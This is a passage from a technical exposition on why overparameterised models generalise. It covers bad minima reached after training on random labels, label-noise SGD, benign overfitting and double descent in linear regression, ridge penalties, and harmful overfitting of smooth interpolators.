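Under plain SGD, almost every network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels from either starting point, and about equally fast. Test accuracy was clearly lower when the network had first been trained on random labels, by up to 40% on CIFAR100, with smaller drops for DenseNet40. Using more randomly labelled copies of each image lowered test accuracy further.

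The networks barely moved from their bad start. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the initial and final weights, divided by the norm of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, this was 0.95 when training started from ordinary random weights and only 0.21 when it started from weights learned on random labels. A toy example with two well-separated clouds of 50 points shows the consequence. SGD found a boundary roughly midway between the clouds when it started from random weights, but after training on random labels it found a needlessly complicated boundary that passed close to some of the points.

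Standard additions to SGD largely removed the damage. Weight decay penalises large weights, data augmentation crops and flips the training images at random, and momentum adds a fraction (here 0.9) of the previous step to each new one. The table gives ResNet18's percentage test accuracy on CIFAR10, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Training on the true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
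|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that explicit regularisation steers the search even far from any minimum, and so matters far more than earlier work had assumed. Momentum alone closes almost the whole gap, and it neither penalises complicated functions nor changes the data. It makes the steps larger, since repeated steps in one direction build to ten times their original size. Liu and colleagues note that very large or unusual learning rates might let plain SGD escape a bad start, so they kept to standard schedules.

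The NeurIPS meta-review of *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020) recommended saying that explicit regularisation "can be" stronger than implicit bias, instead of "is". It also pointed out that regularisation may trade off against the learning rate in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by a constant does not change the layer's output, but each training step changes the direction of smaller weights more. With all three additions, the relative distance for ResNet18 on CIFAR10 was 12.4, which is only possible if the final weights were less than a tenth the size of the starting ones. Larger effective steps may therefore account for part of the recovery.

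### Replications and milder cases

Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues repeated the ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR10 for a 2021 reproducibility challenge, with new code in a different framework and five runs per setting. They confirmed the fall in test accuracy and the recovery with all three additions. They could not reproduce the published measurements of the networks' complexity, and found that the original code blanks out single colour channels instead of whole pixels.

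They also questioned whether the word "global" applies. These networks have zero classification error on the training set, which is the minimum possible. But the networks were trained with the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on how confident the predictions are, so 100% accuracy doesn't prove that this loss is at its lowest.

In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) found a similar drop in test accuracy with up to half of the labels random. They first trained four networks, each on a different image data set, with these partly random labels, and then trained them on the full data with correct labels. Training accuracy was close to perfect, but test accuracy was lower than for networks trained from scratch, and it fell further when the first phase used more random labels or less data.

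In the hardest setting, with a tenth of the data and half of the labels random, data augmentation and a stronger penalty on the weights helped but did not close the gap. Moving the weights 80% of the way back to their initial values worked best. The training method may explain the incomplete recovery, since Lee and colleagues used an adaptive variant of gradient descent and 100 passes through the data, whereas Liu and colleagues used SGD and 350 passes on CIFAR.

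Training first with wrong labels doesn't always lower test accuracy. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (2024), networks first trained with 10% wrong labels kept a more complicated decision boundary afterwards, but their test accuracy was about as high as that of other networks.

### Leaving a bad minimum with label noise

Gradient descent stays at any global minimum it reaches, and SGD does too if the loss there is zero. Under squared loss, example i contributes (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) to the gradient, where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. If the network fits every label exactly, each of these terms is zero, and so is the gradient of every batch. Under cross-entropy, the terms become very small but never reach zero.

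In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) studied a simple way to escape bad minima, which is to add new random noise to the labels at every step. The network cannot memorise this noise as it can fixed errors in a data set, because an image's label is different each time it is used. At a minimum with zero loss, noise εᵢ in a label leaves a gradient of −εᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so the weights keep moving.

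The movement has a preferred direction, as a model with two weights shows. Let the prediction be ab and the correct label 1, so that every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. With a noisy label 1 + ε, the residual is r = ab − 1 − ε, and a step of size η changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (a² − b²).

Without noise, r = 0 at every minimum, so the weights stay there. With noise of standard deviation σ, the average of r² is at least σ². For η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the imbalance a² − b² therefore shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average, and the weights drift towards a = b = 1 or a = b = −1. These are the flattest minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss least. All the minima of this small model make the same prediction, but in a large network, flat and sharp minima can represent different functions.

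Damian and colleagues prove a general version. Started near a minimum with almost zero loss, SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus λR, where

λ = ησ²/B

and B is the batch size. For small steps, R is a quarter of the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. Larger steps, smaller batches and more noise all strengthen the preference for flat minima, and momentum of 0.9 makes λ ten times larger.

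They tested this with ResNet18 on CIFAR10, without augmentation or weight decay. One network started from a minimum prepared with random labels, using Liu and colleagues' method. It fitted all the true training labels but had a test accuracy of only 48%. After it was trained with a 20% chance of flipping each label at each step, its test accuracy was within 1% of that of ordinary SGD from random weights. A second network started from a minimum that full-batch gradient descent had found, with a test accuracy of 76%, and it also reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD.

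Flatness and test accuracy rose together in these runs, but flatness does not guarantee good predictions. Wilson notes that flatness depends on how the weights are parameterised, and that it is easy to construct flatter minima that generalise no better.

### Label noise without a bad start

Later work suggests that label noise can also help a network that starts from ordinary random weights. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at each step. Test accuracy was about 1.5% better than with plain SGD. Their theory covers two-layer linear networks, in which the noise makes the second layer's weights fluctuate, and this shrinks the first layer's weights. As in the model with two weights, the shrinking comes from products of noise terms that do not average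 to zero. The smaller weights can then turn towards the correct solution.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, prove a sharper separation for data with a weak signal and no wrong labels. Each input has two patches. One contains yμ, where μ is a fixed signal vector, and the other contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₚ in each of about d directions. The signal-to-noise ratio is

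SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σₚ√d),

and the result concerns ratios of at most about 1/√n. A two-layer convolutional network can fit such data either by learning μ or by memorising the noise in each example. They compare two methods:

| Method | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | As low as desired | At least 0.24 |
| Gradient descent with random label flips | Stays above a positive constant | At most 2exp(−Cd/n²), for a constant C > 0 |

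The signal grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖² and the memorised noise at a rate proportional to σₚ²d/n, so the noise grows faster when the ratio is low. In standard gradient descent, the network soon fits all the labels using memorised noise, and the gradient shrinks before the network learns much of the signal.

With label noise, each flip partly undoes what the network has memorised about that example, so the memorised noise stops growing at a moderate level. The flips hardly slow the signal's growth, because all the examples share the signal and only a small fraction have flipped labels at any step. The training loss also stays high enough for the signal to keep growing until it dominates the predictions.

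In a simulation of training with label noise, with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and a flipping probability of 0.1, the training loss settled around 0.5 while the test accuracy kept improving. Standard gradient descent brought the training loss almost to zero but predicted poorly. The theorem requires the dimension to be at least of order n², where n is the number of examples. That would be 40,000 here, so the benefit seems to extend beyond the theorem's conditions. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG16 on part of CIFAR10, with noise added to the fine detail of the images. Label noise improved the test accuracy at every level of image noise they tried, and the improvement was larger for noisier images.

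## Linear regression with more parameters than examples

In linear regression we can calculate which minimiser gradient descent selects, how much of the true pattern it misses, and how much error the fitted noise adds, whereas for an image classifier we can only measure these. The same training method gives a nearly optimal predictor for some input distributions and one that is worse than always predicting zero for others.

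### The shortest interpolator

A linear model predicts x·θ, where x is an input of p numbers and θ is a vector of p weights. Suppose the labels are yᵢ = xᵢ·θ⋆ + εᵢ, where θ⋆ holds the true weights and the label noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and y the vector of their labels. When p < n, the squared training loss normally has a single minimiser, the ordinary least-squares solution, but when p > n, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy Xθ = y.

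The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. To find it, look for a solution that is a combination of the training inputs, θ̂ = Xᵀa. Substituting this into Xθ = y gives XXᵀa = y, and therefore

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Any other interpolator has the form θ̂ + v, where v ≠ 0 and Xv = 0. Then v is perpendicular to every training input, and so to θ̂. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖θ̂ + v‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖², so every other interpolator has a larger norm than θ̂.

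Gradient descent started from zero finds this solution without any penalty on large weights. Each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use this to show that the weights converge to θ̂ if the steps are small enough. If the starting weights are not zero, training never changes the part of them that is perpendicular to the training inputs. That part has no effect on the training loss but changes the predictions on new inputs, so a bad start permanently worsens those predictions, much as it did for the image classifiers that had first learned random labels.

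### Lost signal and fitted noise

Putting y = Xθ⋆ + ε into the formula for θ̂ splits it in two:

θ̂ = Πθ⋆ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where Π projects a vector onto the space spanned by the training inputs. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ = E[xxᵀ]. Averaged over the label noise, the excess risk is then

(θ⋆ − Πθ⋆)ᵀ Σ (θ⋆ − Πθ⋆) + σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹].

The first term is the bias, which measures the part of the signal that the training examples do not determine and that the minimum-norm rule sets to zero. The second term is the variance, which measures the effect of the fitted noise on new predictions.

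Both terms are easy to evaluate for isotropic Gaussian inputs, whose p numbers are independent and standard normal. The training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of θ⋆. The bias is therefore ‖θ⋆‖²(1 − n/p). Since Σ is the identity, the variance is σ² times the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The i-th diagonal entry of this matrix is 1 divided by the squared distance from xᵢ to the span of the other training inputs. That squared distance has a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1). Adding up n such entries gives the variance above the threshold p = n:

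variance = σ² · n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2,

variance = σ² · p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2.

In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove the first formula and take the second, for ordinary least squares, from earlier work. The expected variance is infinite between the two ranges because a training input can lie very close to the span of the others. The other labels then almost determine its label, and only huge weights can fit the difference caused by noise.

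For 100 training examples, with ‖θ⋆‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Weights p | Training loss | Variance | Signal lost | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 11 | 9% | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 90% | 4.6 |

With 1,000 weights, the fitted noise does almost no harm, but the model has lost 90% of the signal, so its excess risk of 4.6 is hardly better than the 5.0 from setting every weight to zero. The best interpolating model of this kind has about 181 weights and an excess risk of about 3.5, still far above the 1.0 of least squares with 50 weights. Hastie and colleagues show that if the signal is no stronger than the noise (‖θ⋆‖² ≤ σ²), the interpolator does not beat the zero predictor for any p > n.

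With isotropic inputs, we can't make both terms small because both depend on p/n. To spread out the noise we need many more directions than examples, but to learn the signal we need many fewer. We can do both only if the inputs vary a lot in a few directions, which carry the signal, and a little in many others.

### A theorem about strong and weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out how many weak directions this takes. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the inputs along its principal directions. After setting aside the k strongest directions, we can measure the number of remaining ones by two effective ranks:

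rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Unequal variances lower both. For the infinite sequence of variances 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., r is 2 and R is 3. In general, rₖ ≤ Rₖ ≤ rₖ².

Let m be the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn, where b is a constant. The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If m is at least a constant fraction of n, the expected excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ,

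excess risk ≤ c‖θ⋆‖²λ₁ · max{ √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n) } + c ln(1/δ) σ² · ( m/n + n/Rₘ ),

and the expected excess risk is at least (σ²/c)(m/n + n/Rₘ). (In the upper bound, σ² stands for a slightly different measure of the noise, which limits its tails.)

The term m/n is the usual variance from estimating m weights from n examples, since the model has enough data to learn the m strong directions as an ordinary regression would. The term n/Rₘ is the variance added by interpolation. The model fits n noisy labels using about Rₘ weak directions, so this term is small if Rₘ is much larger than n. The sum of the two terms appears in both the upper and the lower bound, so it gives the size of the variance up to constants.

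The first part of the upper bound limits the lost signal. It contains r₀, the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest variance in any direction. If r₀ is small compared with n, the weak directions together do not hide the strong ones. So there must be very many weak directions, but their total variance cannot be too large.

### Ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones

Take n = 1,000 and inputs with variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.0001 in each of 100,000 others. All of the signal lies in the strong directions. Then r₀ is 20, since the total variance is 10 + 10, and r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both 100,000. As long as the constant b is at most 100, we have m = 10, and the variance factor is

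10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02,

up to constants. A more precise approximation shows that the constants are close to 1 here. Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, summarise it as follows. First find the number κ for which

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.

Each term is roughly the share of a direction's true weight that the model recovers, and the shares have to add up to the number of examples. With D = Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)²,

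variance ≈ σ²D/(n − D) and bias ≈ [κ² Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)²] / (1 − D/n),

where θᵢ is the true weight in direction i. In the example, κ = 0.01 and D = 19.6, which gives a variance of 0.020σ² and a loss of only 0.01% of the signal energy. The same formulas show what happens when we change the weak directions:

| Weak directions | Variance of each | Variance of the fit, divided by σ² | Signal energy lost |
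|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary least squares) | – | 0.010 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 25% |

Fitting every label exactly thus doubles the excess risk compared with a regression on the ten strong directions alone, from about 0.010σ² to 0.020σ², but both numbers are small. With only 2,000 weak directions, the noise is spread over too few directions, and the excess risk is as large as the noise variance. In the last row, the weak directions have a total variance of 1,000, so the fit attributes part of the signal to them instead of to the strong directions.

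The weak parts of two different training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The weak directions contribute about 10 times the identity to the matrix XXᵀ. This contribution acts like a penalty on large weights and shrinks the strong weights by about 1%. The model then has to use the weak directions to fit what remains of the labels, which is essentially the noise. For every training example i, it adds about εᵢ/10 times the weak part of xᵢ to the weights.

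At the training input xᵢ, this addition changes the prediction by εᵢ/10 × 10 = εᵢ, exactly as interpolation requires. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the stored parts. The weak weights have a total squared length of about 1,000σ²/10 = 100σ², so they change a new prediction by a random amount with variance 0.0001 × 100σ² = 0.01σ², or a standard deviation a tenth of the noise's. The noise is still in the weights, but it affects predictions in full only at the training inputs, just as the good interpolator built from a histogram followed the noise only inside tiny boxes around those inputs.

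If the signal lay in the weak directions instead, the model would lose practically all of it. The variance would still be 0.020σ², because its formula contains only the inputs and the noise. Benign overfitting therefore requires the labels to depend mainly on the directions in which the inputs vary most.

### Which input distributions allow it

For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, overfitting is rarely benign. Bartlett and colleagues consider eigenvalues of the form λₖ = k^(−α) ln(k + 1)^(−β) and find that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which means the eigenvalues fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. If they fall as k^(−α) with α > 1, the formula with κ gives a variance that tends to (α − 1)σ², so the overfitting is tempered. If they fall exponentially, as e^(−k), the formula gives a variance of about nσ², so the overfitting is catastrophic.

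Overfitting is benign under broader conditions when the dimension is finite but grows with n. Suppose the eigenvalues fall exponentially and we add a little independent noise of equal variance to each of the p input variables. The same theorem shows that overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total variance of the added noise is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. With exponentially small noise, too many of the original directions would have variances well above the noise level and count as strong.

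The condition is also sensitive to small changes in the covariance matrix. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues construct two sequences of covariance matrices whose relative difference tends to zero in the usual matrix norms. Interpolation is harmless under one, but under the other the variance tends to about 0.17σ². The directions that absorb the noise are so weak that they barely affect these norms. An estimated covariance matrix can therefore look accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether interpolation is safe. However, changing the covariance in k directions, by any amount, changes D/n by at most 3k/n.

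### Double descent

The formulas for isotropic inputs also explain double descent, in which the test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues study a case with 40 examples and 100 available input variables, where ‖θ⋆‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The regression uses only p of the variables, chosen at random, so the signal in the others acts as extra noise. Their formula gives these population risks, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.04:

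| Variables used | 0 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population risk | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 1.57 | 0.67 |

The risk has no first descent in this example, because adding a few random variables raises the risk through variance by more than the added signal lowers it. The risk peaks at the threshold p = n and is lowest at p = 100, where the model interpolates.

At the threshold, only one choice of weights fits the training data exactly, just as only one polynomial of degree less than n passes through n points. With more variables, the fit can be spread over more weights, and the shortest solution becomes shorter. In the earlier example with 100 examples and ‖θ⋆‖² = 5, a formula of Hastie and colleagues gives ‖θ̂‖² ≈ 14.5 at p = 110 and ‖θ̂‖² ≈ 0.61 at p = 1,000. All of these models have zero training loss, so the improvement beyond the threshold comes from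 which minimiser is selected.

However, using more variables is not always better. Suppose the squared true weights fall as 1/j² and we know in advance which variables matter most. In the same setting, the lowest risk is then about 0.12, using the 14 most useful variables, while using all 100 still gives 0.67. The second descent helps mainly when no single variable is informative enough to choose.

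The peak also means that extra data can increase the excess risk. A model with 110 weights has an excess risk of 11.6 with 100 examples, as the first table shows. With only 50 examples, it has a variance of 50/59 ≈ 0.85 and loses 55% of the signal, for an excess risk of about 3.6. The risk is higher with 100 examples because they bring the model close to its threshold.

*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) disputes that this contradicts the classical trade-off between bias and variance. It treats ordinary least squares and minimum-norm regression as two different procedures that coincide at p = n. With a measure of complexity based on prediction, each has its own U-shaped curve over a similar range. This agrees with the calculation above, since a model with 1,000 very small weights is in a meaningful sense simpler than one with 110 large ones.

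### Double descent in neural networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) made the phenomenon widely known by finding it in standard neural networks. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 for 4,000 passes through the data. In some runs they replaced a fixed fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones. On CIFAR10 with correct labels, the test error levelled off around the width at which the network could just fit the training set. With wrong labels, it rose to a clear peak there. On CIFAR100, the test error peaked even without added label noise.

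To cover these cases, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. They hypothesised that making a procedure more complex improves its predictions if this number is well below or well above n, but may improve or worsen them if the two are close. Longer training also raises the complexity. In line with the hypothesis, the test error of large networks trained on noisy labels fell, rose and fell again during a single run. For some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 sentences gave a worse result than training on 4,000.

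Their explanation is the same as for linear regression. At the threshold, the network has only one way to fit the noise, and this ruins the rest of the function. Averaging several networks helped a great deal near the threshold, as expected if the error there is mostly variance. But they called the mechanism in deep networks an open question, and their hypothesis is informal. They do not define "well above", and they chose the 10% cut-off for "almost zero" training error by rule of thumb.

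Later work suggests that the effect is less general. The researchers' blog post about *Deep Double Descent* (2019) notes that the peak is much smaller and easy to miss without added label noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that small networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits also had a more distinct peak when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. In the same experiments, networks trained on CIFAR10 showed a peak without added noise, possibly because more of that dataset's original labels are wrong.

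The second descent during training appears under even narrower conditions. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found it in ResNet18 networks of standard width or wider only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong, and hardly at all in networks of half the standard width. It also disappeared when the images kept 100 or fewer of their principal components. A linear model in the same paper predicts that it vanishes again in very large networks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every sufficiently large network passes through the threshold as it trains.

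### Ridge regularisation

The peak at the threshold comes from insisting on an exact fit. Ridge regression drops this requirement and minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xθ‖² + μ‖θ‖²,

where the penalty μ controls how much training loss the model accepts in return for smaller weights. The solution is (XᵀX + nμI)⁻¹Xᵀy, and it tends to the minimum-norm solution as μ tends to zero. For isotropic inputs, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is μ = σ²p/(n‖θ⋆‖²). In the example with 100 examples, ‖θ⋆‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, their formula for large n and p gives:

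| Weights p | Excess risk without penalty | Excess risk with the best penalty | Training loss with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 110 | 11.6 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 4.59 | 0.18 |

The penalty removes the peak near the threshold, where the global minimiser of the training loss is five or six times worse than a solution that fits the data less closely. With 1,000 weights, the penalty makes almost no difference, because the minimum-norm rule already keeps the weights small. For isotropic inputs, the best positive penalty always beats interpolation, though sometimes by very little.

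In practice we do not know σ² or ‖θ⋆‖², but we can choose μ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each label from a model trained on all the other examples. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic inputs, this does as well as the best penalty in the limit of large n and p. For the interpolator itself, they give a formula that needs no retraining:

estimated test loss = (1/n) Σᵢ [(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ².

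Although the training loss is zero, we can still use the training set to estimate how well the minimum-norm regression procedure predicts. The estimate does not apply to an arbitrary interpolator, which might have been constructed to predict badly between the training inputs.

### When the best model fits the noise

The true weights θ⋆ have a training loss of about 1.0, the variance of the noise. The best ridge solutions all have a lower training loss than this (last column of the ridge table), although one might expect a good model to match it.

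A short calculation explains why. Suppose the true weights are independent normal variables with variance τ², so that the labels have covariance M = τ²XXᵀ + σ²I. The best ridge solution leaves the residuals σ²M⁻¹y, and the expected square of the i-th residual is σ⁴(M⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The expected squared error in predicting yᵢ from the other examples is 1/(M⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, by the standard formula for a conditional variance. Multiplying the two gives

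training loss × test loss ≈ σ⁴.

The test loss is always above σ², so the training loss of the best ridge solution must be below it. The harder the problem, the closer the best solution comes to interpolation. With 1,000 weights, its test loss is 5.59 and its training loss is 1/5.59 ≈ 0.18. If we raised the penalty until the training loss matched the noise level, the excess risk would be about 4.63, slightly worse than the 4.61 of exact interpolation. The differences are small here, but they show that the best prediction can require fitting the labels more closely than the noise level.

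Exact interpolation can even be the best ridge solution when the labels are noisy. In the example with ten strong directions, the weak ones already act like a penalty, and an explicit penalty adds to it. According to the ridge version of the formula with κ, an explicit penalty lowers the excess risk from 0.020σ² to 0.011σ² if the signal energy ‖θ⋆‖² equals σ². If the signal energy is more than about 100 times σ², any positive penalty makes the prediction worse, because the additional loss of signal outweighs the reduction in fitted noise.

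Hastie and colleagues describe a more natural setting in which this happens. The labels depend on a few hidden variables, and each of the many input variables is a noisy measurement of them. As the number of measurements grows, their errors average out, which makes the hidden variables easier to recover. The errors also act as a penalty on large weights. With many more measurements than examples, the best explicit penalty in their calculations was zero, even with noise in the labels. This requires the signal to line up with the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the signal has no particular relation to those directions, a positive penalty is always better.

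These linear models only partly describe neural networks. Very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training behave approximately like linear regression on fixed features, and their fit is close to that of kernel regression. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that these features do not meet their theorem's assumption of independent components. Networks used in practice also learn their features from the data, and none of these formulas covers this.

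### Other norms and other inputs

The Euclidean norm is the natural one for gradient descent, but other training methods correspond to other norms. In some settings, the widely used optimiser Adam selects the interpolator whose largest absolute weight is smallest. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the theory to such methods. It considers the norms ‖θ‖ₚ = (Σⱼ|θⱼ|^p)^(1/p), where p now denotes the type of norm. The Euclidean norm has p = 2, the sum of absolute weights has p = 1, and p = ∞ gives the largest absolute weight. An earlier theorem, in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), allowed any norm but relied on Gaussian inputs. The new result requires only independent input variables with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

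Let S be the number of strong variables, N the number of weak ones, s² the variance of each weak one, and q the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. With the signal confined to the strong variables, and up to logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign for every p > 1 if S is much smaller than n and

s² N^(2/q) S^(max(2/p − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ N^(min(2/q, 1)).

For the Euclidean norm, this reduces to s²N ≪ n ≪ N. The total variance of the weak variables must be well below n, and their number well above it, as in the earlier example with 10 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 100,000. For p = ∞, the first condition becomes s²N² ≪ n. In the same example the left side is 1,000,000, so the guarantee no longer applies. For it to apply, each weak variable's variance would have to be well below 10⁻⁷, but it is 10⁻⁴. For p close to 1, the second condition requires far more weak variables. At p = 1.1, N must be much larger than n^5.5.

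The result fails altogether at p = 1. The ℓ₁ norm is popular because it favours solutions with few non-zero weights, and it also allows benign overfitting when the inputs are Gaussian and there are enough variables. Barzilai and Shamir instead use more than 2n·2ⁿ variables that each equal +s or −s with equal probability. With all the true weights set to zero and a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. This bound grows without limit as n increases.

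The two cases differ in how large the weak variables' weights must be to fit the noise. Once the strong weights are chosen, the weak variables must fit the residuals. With Gaussian inputs, the smallest norm of the weak weights that achieves this is proportional to the Euclidean length of the residuals, so minimising it gives strong weights close to the least-squares ones, which average over all the examples. With so many coin flips, every possible pattern of signs occurs among the weak variables, and the smallest norm is proportional to the largest single residual. The strong weights then depend on the few most extreme labels and do not converge as data accumulate.

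## Smooth functions through noisy points

Benign overfitting in linear regression required many more input directions than training examples. In many data sets, the number of measurements per example is fixed and often small, and only the number of examples grows. A sufficiently flexible function can still pass through every noisy label, and the smoothest such function is a natural choice. For the usual measures of smoothness, its excess risk does not shrink to zero as the number of examples grows.

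### A theorem about nearly smoothest interpolators

Sobolev norms measure smoothness by the size of a function and its derivatives. For a function f of d variables,

‖f‖ = Σ ( ∫ |Dᵅf(x)|ᵖ dx )^(1/p),

where the sum runs over f itself and all its partial derivatives Dᵅf up to order k. The number p ≥ 1 sets how heavily large values count.

A bump of height 1 and width δ has k-th derivatives of size about δ⁻ᵏ on a region of volume about δᵈ, so the p-th power of its norm is about δ^(d−kp). If kp < d, the norm shrinks towards zero as the bump narrows, and a function could fit every label with spikes of negligible norm. If kp > d, the norm grows as the bump narrows, so a function with a small norm cannot move away quickly from a wrong label.

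Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, consider every interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, for any γ ≥ 1. If k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p and n is large enough, then with high probability all of these interpolators satisfy

excess risk ≥ C · γ^(−pd/(kp−d)),

where C is positive and does not depend on n. The inputs must fill a bounded region with a density bounded above and away from zero, the best predictor must itself be smooth, and the labels must be noisy everywhere but without heavy tails. The loss can be the squared loss, the absolute loss or any other power from 1 upwards.

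In three dimensions with k = 2 and p = 2, the exponent is −6, so allowing twice the smallest norm makes the guaranteed error 64 times smaller. Because k counts derivatives, it must be a whole number, but for p = 2 the permitted range contains no whole number in one, two or four dimensions. The theorem also gives no value for C, so it rules out benign overfitting but does not establish whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic.

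### Why more data does not help

The proof works at the scale of the typical distance between neighbouring inputs, which is about n^(−1/d). It first bounds the smallest norm of an interpolator from above, using a sum of bumps. The bump at each input xᵢ has height yᵢ and ends halfway to the nearest other input, so the bumps do not overlap and their sum interpolates the data. Each bump has a width of about n^(−1/d) and adds about n^((kp−d)/d) to the p-th power of the norm. The n bumps together add about n^(kp/d), so the p-th power of the smallest norm is at most about n^(kp/d).

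Next, Karhadkar and colleagues show that a constant fraction of the training points have no other input within a constant times n^(−1/d) and have a label that is clearly worse than the best prediction but not extremely large. The number of such points stays close to its average because moving one training point changes the nearest-neighbour distance of only a bounded number of others.

The last step uses an inequality for Sobolev functions. Within a distance r of xᵢ, the p-th power of the change in f is at most a constant times r^(kp−d) times the p-th power of the norm of f near xᵢ. The norm has to cover n separate neighbourhoods, so most of them have a share of at most about γᵖn^((kp−d)/d). If r = c·n^(−1/d), the powers of n cancel:

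|change in f|ᵖ ≲ γᵖ · c^(kp−d).

For small enough c, f therefore stays close to the wrong label throughout a ball of radius c·n^(−1/d), for every n. Each ball has volume proportional to cᵈ/n, and the number of balls is proportional to n, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows. The largest suitable c is proportional to γ^(−p/(kp−d)), and raising it to the power d gives the factor in the theorem.

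For example, in a three-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius n^(−1/3)/5 has a volume of about 0.034/n. If a tenth of the n examples have wrong labels, the balls around those examples fill about 0.3% of the cube, whether n is a thousand or a billion. The good interpolator built from a histogram avoided this error because its boxes could shrink faster than the distance between inputs.

Karhadkar and colleagues note in their ICML summary that the region of harm around a mislabelled point matters much more in low dimensions than in high ones. In ten dimensions, the balls with the same relative radius of a fifth would fill only about three parts in 100 million of the cube, although the radius the proof permits also depends on the dimension.

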